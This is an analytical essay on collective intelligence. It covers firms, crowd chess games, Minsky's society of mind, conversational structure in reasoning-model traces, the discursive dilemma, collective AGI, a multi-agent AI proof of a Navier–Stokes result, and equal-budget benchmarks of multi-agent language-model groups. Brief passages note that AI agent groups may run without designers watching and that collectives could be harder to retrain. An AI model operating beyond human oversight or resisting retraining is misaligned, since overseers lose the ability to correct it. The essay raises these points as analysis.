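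*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the slowness of firms with the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as any individual would, but the company adds nothing at that moment. Its contributions, such as procedures and a well-placed guard, come from planning that may have taken months.

Bostrom also reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems that vastly outperform every existing one across many general domains, so by definition no present-day firm could qualify. The term is of limited use for judging firms, since a firm can fall short of superintelligence and still be generally intelligent, as every human does. Slowness doesn't rule out general intelligence either, unless the task has a deadline.

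Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so a collective that lacks quality might still invent something that has it. One reader of AISafety.info's answer goes further and sees no reason why a clever enough arrangement of human-level minds could not imitate a single deeper mind. Nobody has shown how to arrange them to do this.

### Aircraft and Go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, has compared corporations with superintelligences. He mainly contrasts designing aircraft with playing Go. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could because the work can be divided. One team designs the wing, another designs the landing gear, and they agree on how the parts fit together. A company the size of Microsoft entering a Go tournament in 2010 could let its strongest player play, but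 it probably couldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion.

Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, because someone has to weigh the whole position at once and a committee has no obvious way to do this better than its best member. He suspects that many firms are worse at strategy than their own chief executives. The commenter on the AI Impacts page points out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a bad policy. Outsiders had seen the mistake for years, but it continued because they couldn't make money by correcting it.

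Two of his other points concern growth. Thinking speed does not add up across people, so a firm of a hundred thousand people reasons no faster than its members when each step depends on the last. Firms also seldom improve their own reasoning. Very few run internal prediction markets, for example, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers. Most of a firm's thinking also takes place in human brains, which management can't redesign. This last point has weakened now that firms can hand some of their thinking to AI models, which they can replace with better ones.

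This is a persuasive argument that corporations are not superintelligences, but it bears much less on whether they are general. Yudkowsky grants that corporations, being made of humans, can use general intelligence and pursue goals across many domains.

### Kasparov against the World

Chess is a good test of the Go argument because a large crowd has played a world champion and left a detailed record. Yudkowsky cites this game, which Garry Kasparov won, but the way he won and the closeness of the game complicate the lesson.

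The game began on 21 June 1999 on Microsoft's gaming site. Kasparov moved every other day. The site posted his move at 3 p.m. New York time, anyone could vote on a reply until 9 the next morning, and the reply with the most votes became the World's move (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999). Four young players acted as coaches and published recommendations. They included Etienne Bacrot, 16, who had become the youngest grandmaster in history two years earlier, and Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, according to Microsoft's *Garry Kasparov Calls MSN World Challenge "One for the History Books"* (1999). More than 50,000 people voted at least once, and the World held out for 62 moves.

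The voters varied widely in skill. Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* reports that 2.4% of the votes in one round were for illegal moves, and that obviously bad moves sometimes got as much as 10%. These votes did little harm because a chess position has roughly thirty legal moves, so bad votes scatter, as wrong guesses did in Kosinski's imaginary groups.

But filtering out bad moves doesn't produce good ones, and Krush did much of the work of finding them. The other coaches mostly ignored the public forum, where strong amateurs were posting analysis among the insults. Krush read it, corresponded with grandmasters, and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each, so anyone could see which lines others had already refuted and work on something else. On the tenth move she proposed a queen move that no one had played before, which she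 had found while looking at positions on a pocket chess set. It won the vote narrowly, and Kasparov called it a great move. Nielsen writes that the World always played what she recommended from then until move 50.

Kasparov came to believe that he was really playing Krush and her management team, but from her own account the credit seems more widely shared. Grandmaster Alexander Khalifman came up with the idea behind the eighteenth move. A forum member who called himself Yasha first suggested the twenty-sixth, and another grandmaster spent a night checking it before Krush felt able to recommend it. She estimates that casual voters cast 90–95% of the votes, so the forum's work would have been wasted if nobody had told them its conclusions.

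Nielsen concludes that the World played better than any of its members could have. That may be right, but a commenter on his essay, a strong player himself, was less surprised. He put Kasparov about 300–400 rating points above Krush and 150 above Khalifman. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. That gives Krush 0.09–0.15 and Khalifman about 0.30, so a hard fight against Kasparov was well within the reach of the World's best contributors. The ratings also come from games played at the board. With a day or more per move, players can consult books and move the pieces around, which shrinks a champion's advantage. The commenter would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at that pace.

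Even on this sceptical reading, a handful of good players in contact with each other did better than one would expect from any of them alone, which qualifies Yudkowsky's contrast. Chess analysis is easier to divide than it seems, because people can explore different branches of the tree and use a shared record to build on each other's results. Dividing the work took a lot of time, and the same crowd would have played a five-minute game very badly. It also took good organisation. The former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World team that used a different system of coordination, although one game against each opponent is too few to show that the system made the difference.

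More recent games don't suggest that a team's size determines how well it plays. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that about 70,000 people lost to the former champion Viswanathan Anand in 2024. The following year, more than 143,000 held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a variant with shuffled starting positions. That team cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, according to TarjeiJS's Chess.com report, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. This is about 16,000 votes a move, so the typical member sat out most of the game. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it lost the vote by only 700.

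None of these teams could do anything except play chess. The same people could have organised themselves to write a legal brief, but they would have needed other experts, a different kind of record and probably a better way to make decisions than voting. Each person would have brought their own general intelligence from the chess game to the new task.

### Is a firm's generality borrowed?

The central objection is that a firm can take on law, chemistry and logistics because it employs people who can each learn such things. Without them, only buildings, software and a filing system would remain. On this view, the employees' general intelligence does not make the firm itself generally intelligent.

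Writers who take firms seriously as agents concede much of this. Kuipers says that most of a corporation's knowledge is in its members' minds and skills, and that the corporation itself has no imagination. Apple's products, for example, depended on Jobs's ability to picture them. Farrell and colleagues argue more generally that markets and bureaucracies work only because individual humans can perceive a changing world, build new models of it and set themselves new goals. They use the comparison with markets to argue that large AI models aren't agents either. That conclusion looks weaker now that people routinely run such models as agents, but it is separate from their claim about institutions.

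One reply is that everything intelligent is made of parts. A person's general intelligence depends on neurons, none of which can learn French. Kuipers similarly compares employees with cells and organs. If a system's generality didn't count as its own because it depended on parts, a person's wouldn't either.

The comparison with neurons answers only the weaker form of the objection. It shows that organisation can produce general intelligence from parts that lack it, but gives no reason to think that firms do this. A brain's generality has to come from the way its neurons are connected, because the neurons themselves are not generally intelligent. Employees are generally intelligent before they join a firm, so the range of work the firm can do would look much the same whether its structure added a great deal or nothing.

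A defender could point to the airliner, which no engineer could design alone, but designing one may take a very large amount of ordinary ability rather than a new kind. An engineer who lived for ten thousand years, or thought a thousand times faster, might work through the wing, the engines and the wiring in turn. *Superintelligence 5* argues similarly that a fast enough individual should be able to do whatever a comparable collective can, including trying several approaches one after another. If so, the firm has overcome a shortage of time and memory, which is a huge practical achievement, but it has not extended the kinds of thing that a human mind can learn.

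A better reply is that people borrow too. Nobody invents language, arithmetic or the scientific method for themselves. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the capacity to learn from other people's experience is the secret of human evolutionary success. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, a machine-learning researcher gives his personal belief that humans became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another in order to plan together. He therefore finds it difficult to separate individual from collective intelligence at all. His claim about evolution would be hard to test, but the reply needs only a weaker one. A child who grew up with no human contact would learn no linear algebra, so a person, who seems to be the standard example of a general intelligence, is partly the product of a collective.

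However, people mostly take from culture material to learn from, and they still do the learning themselves. A cat in a library can't learn from the books, because access to them doesn't give it the ability to do so. A person who loses access to every book and colleague can still work out how an unfamiliar tool behaves, whereas a firm that loses its people can't work out anything. Both depend on others, but the firm depends on them for the ability to learn and work things out.

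A firm's procedures, records and habits can persist and shape each new recruit even as its staff turns over completely. The firm therefore doesn't depend on any particular person, but it does need people in nearly every post that calls for judgement.

Judged by performance alone, a large and versatile firm has a strong claim to be generally intelligent, and it matters little to customers or competitors whether that generality comes from the organisation or its staff. The source matters when the members change. A company that replaced its staff with narrow programs could still take on unfamiliar kinds of work if its generality came from the organisation. If the generality came from the staff, the company could do only what its programs could already do. Nobody can run this experiment with people, because every possible recruit is already generally intelligent, but engineers who build groups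 of AI agents can, because they choose how narrow to make each one.

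## Where does a single agent end and a collective begin?

Before researchers can vary the members of a group in an experiment, they have to decide what counts as a member. This is easy with people, since each has a body and a brain, but harder with a language model. One model can write an argument between several characters, and the same model can run as ten thousand copies that send each other messages. People describe both as groups of agents, although the first is one program producing one stream of text.

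Some writers reject the idea that a collective needs members that could each act alone, because they think every mind is already a collective.

### Minsky's society of mind

In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, "each mindless by itself", which produce intelligence when joined in the right way. He calls these processes agents, but they are much simpler than anything that perceives, reasons and pursues goals. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), each is about as complex as a subroutine, a short piece of a program that does one job.

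The theory grew partly out of a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. It used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks, and it needed hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp. No single method worked well alone. For example, the robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image, so it also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. Allen Newell, another founder of AI, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context wherever it goes. Minsky and Papert found that even a simple activity had too many subtasks for a solver of that kind.

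Minsky also suggested how such a society could learn. A "K-line" is an agent that only switches on a particular set of other agents. When a mind solves a problem, it can form a K-line that records which agents were active. When a similar problem comes up later, the K-line switches those agents on again.

He called a process an "agent" when viewing it from outside as one thing, and an "agency" when viewing it as a set of working parts. On this usage, whether a mind is one or many depends on how closely you look.

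However, Singh warns against treating these societies as human communities, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialists. Most of these agents are too simple to understand each other's languages, and Minsky (1977), in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, considered how this simplicity affects communication within a single mind. Outside the robot, Grasp could not copy any part of a tower by itself, so comparing the group with its members working apart would tell us very little. Minsky's theory describes how general intelligence could arise from narrow parts, but it does not make a mind a group in the way that a firm is. It is also largely untested, since few people have tried to build much of it.

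### Intelligence as a social product

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend a newer version of the view. They think the common expectation that AI will produce one enormous, self-improving mind is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social unit. They argue that primate intelligence grew with the size of the group and that language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing and bureaucracy, in their account, then stored some of that knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

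They argue that language models continue this sequence because the models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. They also expect the next leap to come from large mixed societies of people and AI agents, which would need their own institutions.

This history is plausible, but it mostly concerns where minds get their abilities. It doesn't settle how many minds there are at a given moment, since a woman who learned everything she knows from her village is still one person.

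Their other argument is about what happens inside a single model while it reasons. It rests on an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote.

### Voices inside one model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking, called a trace, before it answers. Developers usually train it by rewarding correct answers. Kim and colleagues collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. They compared the traces with the output of ordinary models, including two built from the same base models as the reasoning models.

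Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, read each trace and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and then answering it, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, with scores between .63 and .86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

After adjusting for the problem and trace length, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's traces were still 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain more than one question-and-answer exchange. The gap was 21 points for shifts of viewpoint and 19 for reconciliation, and QwQ-32B's gaps were larger. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was interrupted by an objection that it was using the wrong molecule, while the ordinary model reached a wrong answer without correcting itself.

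These differences could be a side effect of better reasoning, so Kim and colleagues also altered the behaviour directly. As a model writes, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into 32,768 features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. One feature responds to words like "Oh!" when people take turns in conversation. They then added this feature to the model's state at every step:

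$$h'_t = h_t + s\,d$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at token $t$, $d$ is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and $s$ is how strongly the researchers push in that direction. They did this in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They had the small model play Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

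On 1,024 of these puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when $s$ was 10 and fell to 23.8% when $s$ was −10. All four conversational behaviours also rose and fell with $s$.

Two training experiments suggest the same thing. In one, a small model received rewards only for correct answers and the right format. As its accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, its output included more self-questioning and began referring to the model as "we". In the other, models first trained on solutions written either as dialogues or as monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue version of one model was right 38% of the time and the monologue version 28%. For a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%.

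### How much the conversation explains

The doubling of accuracy comes from one carefully chosen feature. Conversational features picked at random improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random non-conversational features.

The "Oh!" feature also made the model check its work more, adding almost six checks per trace. A model that stops to check its sums should do better at arithmetic puzzles whether or not the pause looks like a change of speaker. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, habits such as checking and working backwards account for about a fifth of the gain. They call the rest a direct effect of the feature, but this only means that the habits they measured don't explain it.

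The comparison between dialogues and monologues is better evidence that the conversational form helps. But the characters in the dialogues question and correct each other, so the dialogues may simply have given the model better examples of how to check itself.

Evans and colleagues claim more than these results support when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The experiments that changed the models' behaviour used small models on Countdown and on spotting false political headlines. The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on hard problems is correlational.

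### Do the voices make a group?

Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini how many distinct voices each trace contained. It found five in the chemistry trace and seven in one where DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a single sentence. To check its counting, they gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its counts were close to the true numbers, with a rank correlation of .86. It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four.

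This shows that Gemini can count people when they are present. It would presumably also find seven voices in a play with seven characters, even though one author wrote them all. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for recording AI reasoning so that others can audit it, takes the opposite view to the society of thought. It argues that refuting a claim requires somebody to hold a contrary position and press it, and that a lone model "contains no second side" because it draws all its words from closely related probabilities. If this means that a lone model can't refute itself, it is too strong, because DeepSeek-R1 dropped wrong ideas partway through its traces, much as a person can find a hole in their own proof. But the objection is partly right, since no voice in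 a trace has a stake in its position, and an objector can appear in one line and never return.

The voices also can't work separately. They share one context window and one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce every response. Each voice therefore has access to everything the others have written in the trace, and none has information that the others lack. To find out how well the sceptical voice would do alone, a researcher would have to start a second run of the model and tell it to be sceptical. That would create two agents, and the researcher could then compare the pair's performance with each agent's alone.

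Kim and colleagues did not make that comparison. They studied how one agent reasons best, and the most natural reading of their results is that it reasons better using a method people developed by arguing with each other.

### How three judges become one court

A collective can also become a single agent, but it needs reasonably coherent beliefs, which are surprisingly hard to get by voting. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates the problem with a court of three judges. The law requires them to find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

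| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but by majority vote the court holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma.

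Other rules besides majority voting have this problem. List and Pettit proved a theorem about rules that turn members' judgments into a group's judgments. Suppose a rule must work for every combination of consistent opinions, give all members equal weight, and decide each proposition only by members' opinions on that proposition, in the same way for all propositions. No such rule always produces group judgments that are complete and consistent and that include whatever follows from them. "Complete" means that, for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation.

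The proof is short for three judges. Under the conditions, the court can only count votes, and two votes must have the same effect on every question. If two votes are enough to accept a proposition, the court accepts that there was a contract, that it was breached, and that the defendant is not liable, which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the court can't accept "not liable", so it has to accept "liable", which has one vote. Liability implies that there was a contract, so the court must accept that too, even though it has only two votes.

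Counting votes on each proposition also discards the connections between the propositions. List and Pettit describe a second court with the same totals, in which two judges accept both the contract and the breach but deny liability, and the third denies both but accepts liability. All three judges are inconsistent, but a rule that uses only the totals treats their court the same as the first one.

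A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions:

| Procedure | Verdict in the example | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on p and q, then derive the verdict | Liable | Two of the three judges disagree with the verdict |
| Vote on the verdict and let it override the votes on p and q | Not liable | The majority's views on p and q can't both stand |
| Let one judge decide everything | That judge's own verdict | The other judges have no influence |
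| Accept only what every judge accepts | None | The court can't decide the case |

Majority voting also works if the members' opinions are similar enough in structure. The group then gives up nothing, but it can't count on such similarity. The first two procedures produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions, so whoever chooses the procedure may also be choosing the outcome.

A court that derives its verdict from p and q has a view that is not just the sum of its members' views. Suppose that liability has three requirements, and that each of three judges thinks a different one is missing. Every judge would find the defendant not liable. But two of the three accept each requirement, so a court that votes on the requirements will find the defendant liable.

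The same thing can happen to AI agents. Three of them could vote separately on two lemmas and on a theorem that follows from the two together, and the majority could accept both lemmas but reject the theorem. Asking each agent to check its own reasoning would not help, because each agent's votes are already consistent. Somebody has to check the group's conclusions against each other.

### Group agents and artificial agents

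A group needs more than consistent judgments to be an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says an agent must have states that function as beliefs and goals, and the capacity to act on them. He thinks that many firms, courts and states meet these conditions. Workers on strike may not, even though they cooperate, because each worker may still be deciding individually. He treats a group as an agent in its own right when the best explanation of its behaviour has to refer to the group's own beliefs and goals.

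List suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, running on "social" hardware instead of electronics. The parallel lets us apply the same conditions to a company and a robot, although meeting them doesn't make either one generally intelligent.

List also notes a limit to the parallel between group agents and AI systems. A group agent is made up of people, so its actions depend on theirs. An AI system usually has human designers but can keep operating without them. The theorem about judges therefore applies to groups of people, and List says he has no equivalent for AI systems.

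A group of AI agents fits both descriptions. It depends on its members as a court depends on its judges, so the theorem applies to it. Its human designers may no longer be watching it.

### Copies of one model

The members of such a group may all be copies of one model. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) argued that this was likely even if developers trained only one artificial general intelligence, since they would want to copy it to get more work done. Copies that produced new knowledge would work better if they could share it. Ngo called the resulting group a collective AGI.

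Ngo distinguishes a collective AGI from a single AGI made of modules that developers train together, and from a network of specialised AI services. Each member of a collective AGI is generally intelligent by itself and can take on different roles. The collective therefore resembles a firm, and as with a firm, it is unclear whether the generality belongs to the organisation itself.

A collective AGI would be easier to reorganise than a single mind. Its members could change who reports to whom, or how they settle disagreements, whereas a single mind's modules have trained together and fit each other rigidly. The rigid fit has advantages too, and Ngo expects a human with a brain twice the normal size to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

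A collective AGI might be harder to retrain than a single AGI. If the group succeeds or fails as a whole, it may be unclear which member was responsible. An agent that starts learning a new skill can also get in the others' way, which lowers everyone's reward, so the agent learns to stop trying. Ngo also guesses that a collective would pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AGI of equal ability because the collective's members may want different things, although competition between them could have the opposite effect.

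A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and compared the question to deciding which icy bodies count as planets. The commenter listed nine degrees of similarity between two AIs. At one end, they are identical down to the last bit. In the middle, they have the same network but no memories in common, and at the far end even their architectures differ. Two copies that start out identical can move along this scale within seconds, because reading different documents gives each one information the other lacks.

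The commenter also proposed a practical test, which is to cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether both sides still pursue goals effectively. Copies with separate memories would usually pass, and so would two departments of a firm. The voices in a reasoning trace would fail because there are no cables between them.

This test gives a clear answer at any one moment, but the answer can change. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy a subtask, and later combine the results. Such a system might go from one agent to fifty and back to one within a day.

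### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest well-known case is a mathematical proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's agents had proved it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

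According to OpenAI's published outline of how it organised the work, all the agents ran on the same internal model. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages to other agents in their own group. OpenAI's researchers told some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

The researchers also intervened during the search. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*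 describes the agents as autonomous and as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions seem fair.

OpenAI credits the proof to a group of agents, and its account shows that earlier results and ideas from several groups fed into the search. It did not disclose which agents contributed which steps, how they divided the work, or whether some of them supervised others. One agent may have had the decisive idea and written most of the argument, or hundreds may have supplied pieces that none of them could have found alone.

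According to the published totals, the agents sent 2.7 million messages while writing about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, or about the length of a short book. A few messages may have mattered enormously, but the average suggests that most of the reasoning took place inside individual agents.

Other people arguably belong to the collective too. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had earlier seen that an outside force, which most experts left out of the equations, might be the way to break them. The agents' proof also relies on such a force. If their model was trained on this work, or they read about it online, they had help from mathematicians who never exchanged a message with them.

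### What makes the boundary a matter of degree

Memory is the main difference between the Navier–Stokes agents and the voices in a trace. Every voice has access to the whole trace, while each of the 10,000 agents had its own context and could have information that the others lacked. Many arrangements fall in between. In Han's clue-card puzzle, agents had separate cards but shared one table of facts, and OpenAI's groups shared a limited memory through summaries that Codex produced.

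Bandwidth, the amount of information that members can exchange in a given time, also comes in degrees. People have to compress their thoughts into speech, but Ngo notes that AI agents could send each other data at an arbitrarily high rate. If two copies exchanged their entire internal states at every step, neither would have any private thoughts, and counting them as two would make little sense. Agents that exchange a short message every 48,000 tokens are much more like colleagues who meet occasionally.

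Shared weights matter less than one might expect. They give copies the same skills and many of the same weaknesses, and any lesson the model learns in training reaches all of them. But two copies with different information can disagree, much as identical twins can. In ordinary speech, agents can also remain the same agents after their weights change. OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version of the model partway through the search and still described them as the same agents.

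Agents can share a goal at one level and have opposing goals at another. OpenAI's groups had the same weights, yet some were trying to prove what others were trying to disprove. Both were working to settle a question that people had chosen for them. The three judges, by contrast, all wanted a correct verdict throughout but still reached an incoherent one.

Because these four features can vary separately, a system has no single correct number of agents. A regulator might reasonably treat OpenAI's whole system as one agent, because one company ran it for one purpose. Measuring collective intelligence requires smaller units that can work apart, in this case the individual agents with their separate contexts. The obvious experiment would give 10,000 of them the same model, starting material and number of tokens, but no way to send messages. OpenAI has not reported such an experiment, so nobody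 outside the company can tell how much the 2.7 million messages helped.

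## When does a group of AI models beat its members working apart?

Researchers have compared communicating agents with isolated ones, usually in groups of four or five, on much smaller tasks than Navier–Stokes. The results depend mostly on whether some members know things that others don't.

### Why the budgets have to be equal

Five agents that debate for three rounds call their model 15 times, while a single agent calls it once. Extra calls tend to improve accuracy even if the agents never read each other's work, because a researcher can take a vote among the answers. A group that beats a single agent may therefore have gained nothing from its discussion.

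Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, measured how much this matters by re-examining nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent set-ups. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer, and the study also reported a baseline that drew several answers from one model. In 53 of the 123, the multi-agent system did not beat that baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 original wins over a single answer were large enough to rule out chance. Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points worse on average.

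The nine studies are not a fair sample of the field. Six of them are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, and one supplied more than a third of the set-ups. Together, the studies are good evidence that the choice of baseline can decide the result, but they can't show how often groups fail in general.

### The equal-budget ladder

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, the equal-budget ladder. It starts by converting a group's token use into an equivalent number of independent agents. If an independent agent writes 1,000 tokens per question on average and a group of four writes 8,000 in total, the group's budget is eight agents.

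The group then has to beat a single agent, a majority vote of eight independent agents, and finally pass@8, which is the probability that at least one of the eight is right. For a budget of $n$ agents, the highest baseline is pass@$n$.

Suppose that each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and that the group's budget is three agents. The baselines are

$$\text{vote of three} = 0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

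$$\text{pass@3} = 1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

The majority vote is right when at least two of the three agents are right. A group that scores 63% has beaten a single agent, but its members would score higher by voting without discussion. At 80% the group beats the vote, though it may only be recognising the right answer when one member produces it. That can't fully explain a score above 93.6%, because at least one member working alone produces the right answer only 93.6% of the time.

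To see why, suppose $n$ agents answer a question separately and a rule of any kind chooses one of their answers. The rule may count votes, weigh the agents' confidence, or give everything they wrote to a judge, however skilled. The chosen answer can be right only if at least one agent is right, so the probability that it is right is at most pass@$n$, the probability that at least one agent is right. This holds for every question, so it also holds for the average over all questions. A group that scores above pass@$n$ must therefore be producing right answers that its members would not have produced apart.

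The proof covers only rules that choose one of the answers. The average of ten guesses at a river's length usually differs from every guess, and it can be closer to the truth than any of them. The ladder therefore suits right-or-wrong questions better than estimates.

The example also assumes the agents have a 60% chance on every question. If the model always solved 60% of the questions and always failed the rest, the vote and pass@3 would both be 60%. Copies of one model fall between these two cases, so He and colleagues estimate both baselines from many separate runs on each question. They count the tokens that agents write but not those they read, which favours groups whose members read a lot of messages.

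### When every member sees the same question

He and colleagues first tested groups whose members all had the whole question. They built three published designs with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B: a debate, a shared message board, and a coordinator that hands out subtasks. On six benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science to software repair, none beat a majority vote with the same budget. Groups built with a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored about 90% on the science questions, which was not clearly above a single agent and was 4 to 5 points below pass@$n$.

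When the 27B model reviewed the answers of a group of 9B agents and picked one, accuracy was 4 to 13 points higher than with the vote on the four benchmarks where the researchers tried it. But that gain came from using a stronger judge. When a 9B model did the reviewing, accuracy clearly improved on only one of the four benchmarks.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions of general and professional knowledge. The debaters scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 separate attempts scored about 58%. The difference could easily be chance, but the debate used as many tokens as 22 attempts, so it should have had an advantage. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never talked.

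### What a message can add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion in such cases. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a group would write on the basis of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This result is called the data processing inequality. A message can't carry more information about the answer than the context it summarises.

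The best possible agent with the full context makes no more errors than the best possible agent with only the message, because an agent with the context could write the same message to itself and then reason exactly as a colleague who read only the message would.

This argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, however long it is, but real models overlook things in long contexts. An agent that does so is in effect working from a damaged copy of $C$, and the inequality no longer guarantees that it will match a group. Tran and Kiela point this out themselves and predict that groups will become competitive as the damage grows.

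The inequality also covers only information, not the work needed to use it. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, 83 and 97, so being told them gives you no new information in this sense, but it saves you the time needed to find them. The argument therefore can't prove that discussion is useless to a model with limited computation, and only experiments can settle that.

In their own experiments, Tran and Kiela used questions that require linking several facts, such as finding a person through a place and a date. They gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same number of thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and the best group design, debate, averaged 38.0%. The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100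 tokens, which was too few for either arrangement to reason. The PACE audit includes these results, so they aren't separate evidence. They also don't cover cases where no single agent has all of $C$.

### Facts that no single member has

Suppose four people must choose one of three sites for a clinic. All of them know that site A is cheap and central. One also knows that A floods, another that its access road will close, a third that the price of B has dropped, and the fourth that B is about to get a bus station. None of them alone has enough reason to give up A, but their combined knowledge favors B. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task. Human groups often get such tasks wrong because they mostly discuss the facts that everyone already knows.

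He and colleagues gave groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents a benchmark of 65 such decisions, called HiddenBench. The results depended heavily on what the agents were able to send each other:

| What the agents exchanged | Group accuracy | pass@$n$ at the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84% | 73% |
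| All facts, with members' comments attached | 88% | 69% |
| Their own private facts and nothing else | 96% | 65% |

All five groups beat the majority vote, which is easy here because most agents working alone choose the decoy. Only the last three beat pass@$n$. Debate did worse than sharing facts because agents sent conclusions they had drawn from partial evidence, and other agents adopted them instead of asking for the missing facts. Comments could cause the same problem, and in one recorded case an argument misled an agent that already had every fact.

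The 31-point lead in the last row is too large to come from reading that the token count left out. Even with the tokens of about 20 independent agents, pass@$n$ would have reached only 80%. Passing on private facts also beat pass@$n$ with the 9B model and a 35B model.

Still, a single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%, about the same as the four agents that each held some of the facts. Sharing facts made up for how the researchers had divided them, which is valuable when facts really are scattered, but it gave the group no ability that a fully informed member lacked.

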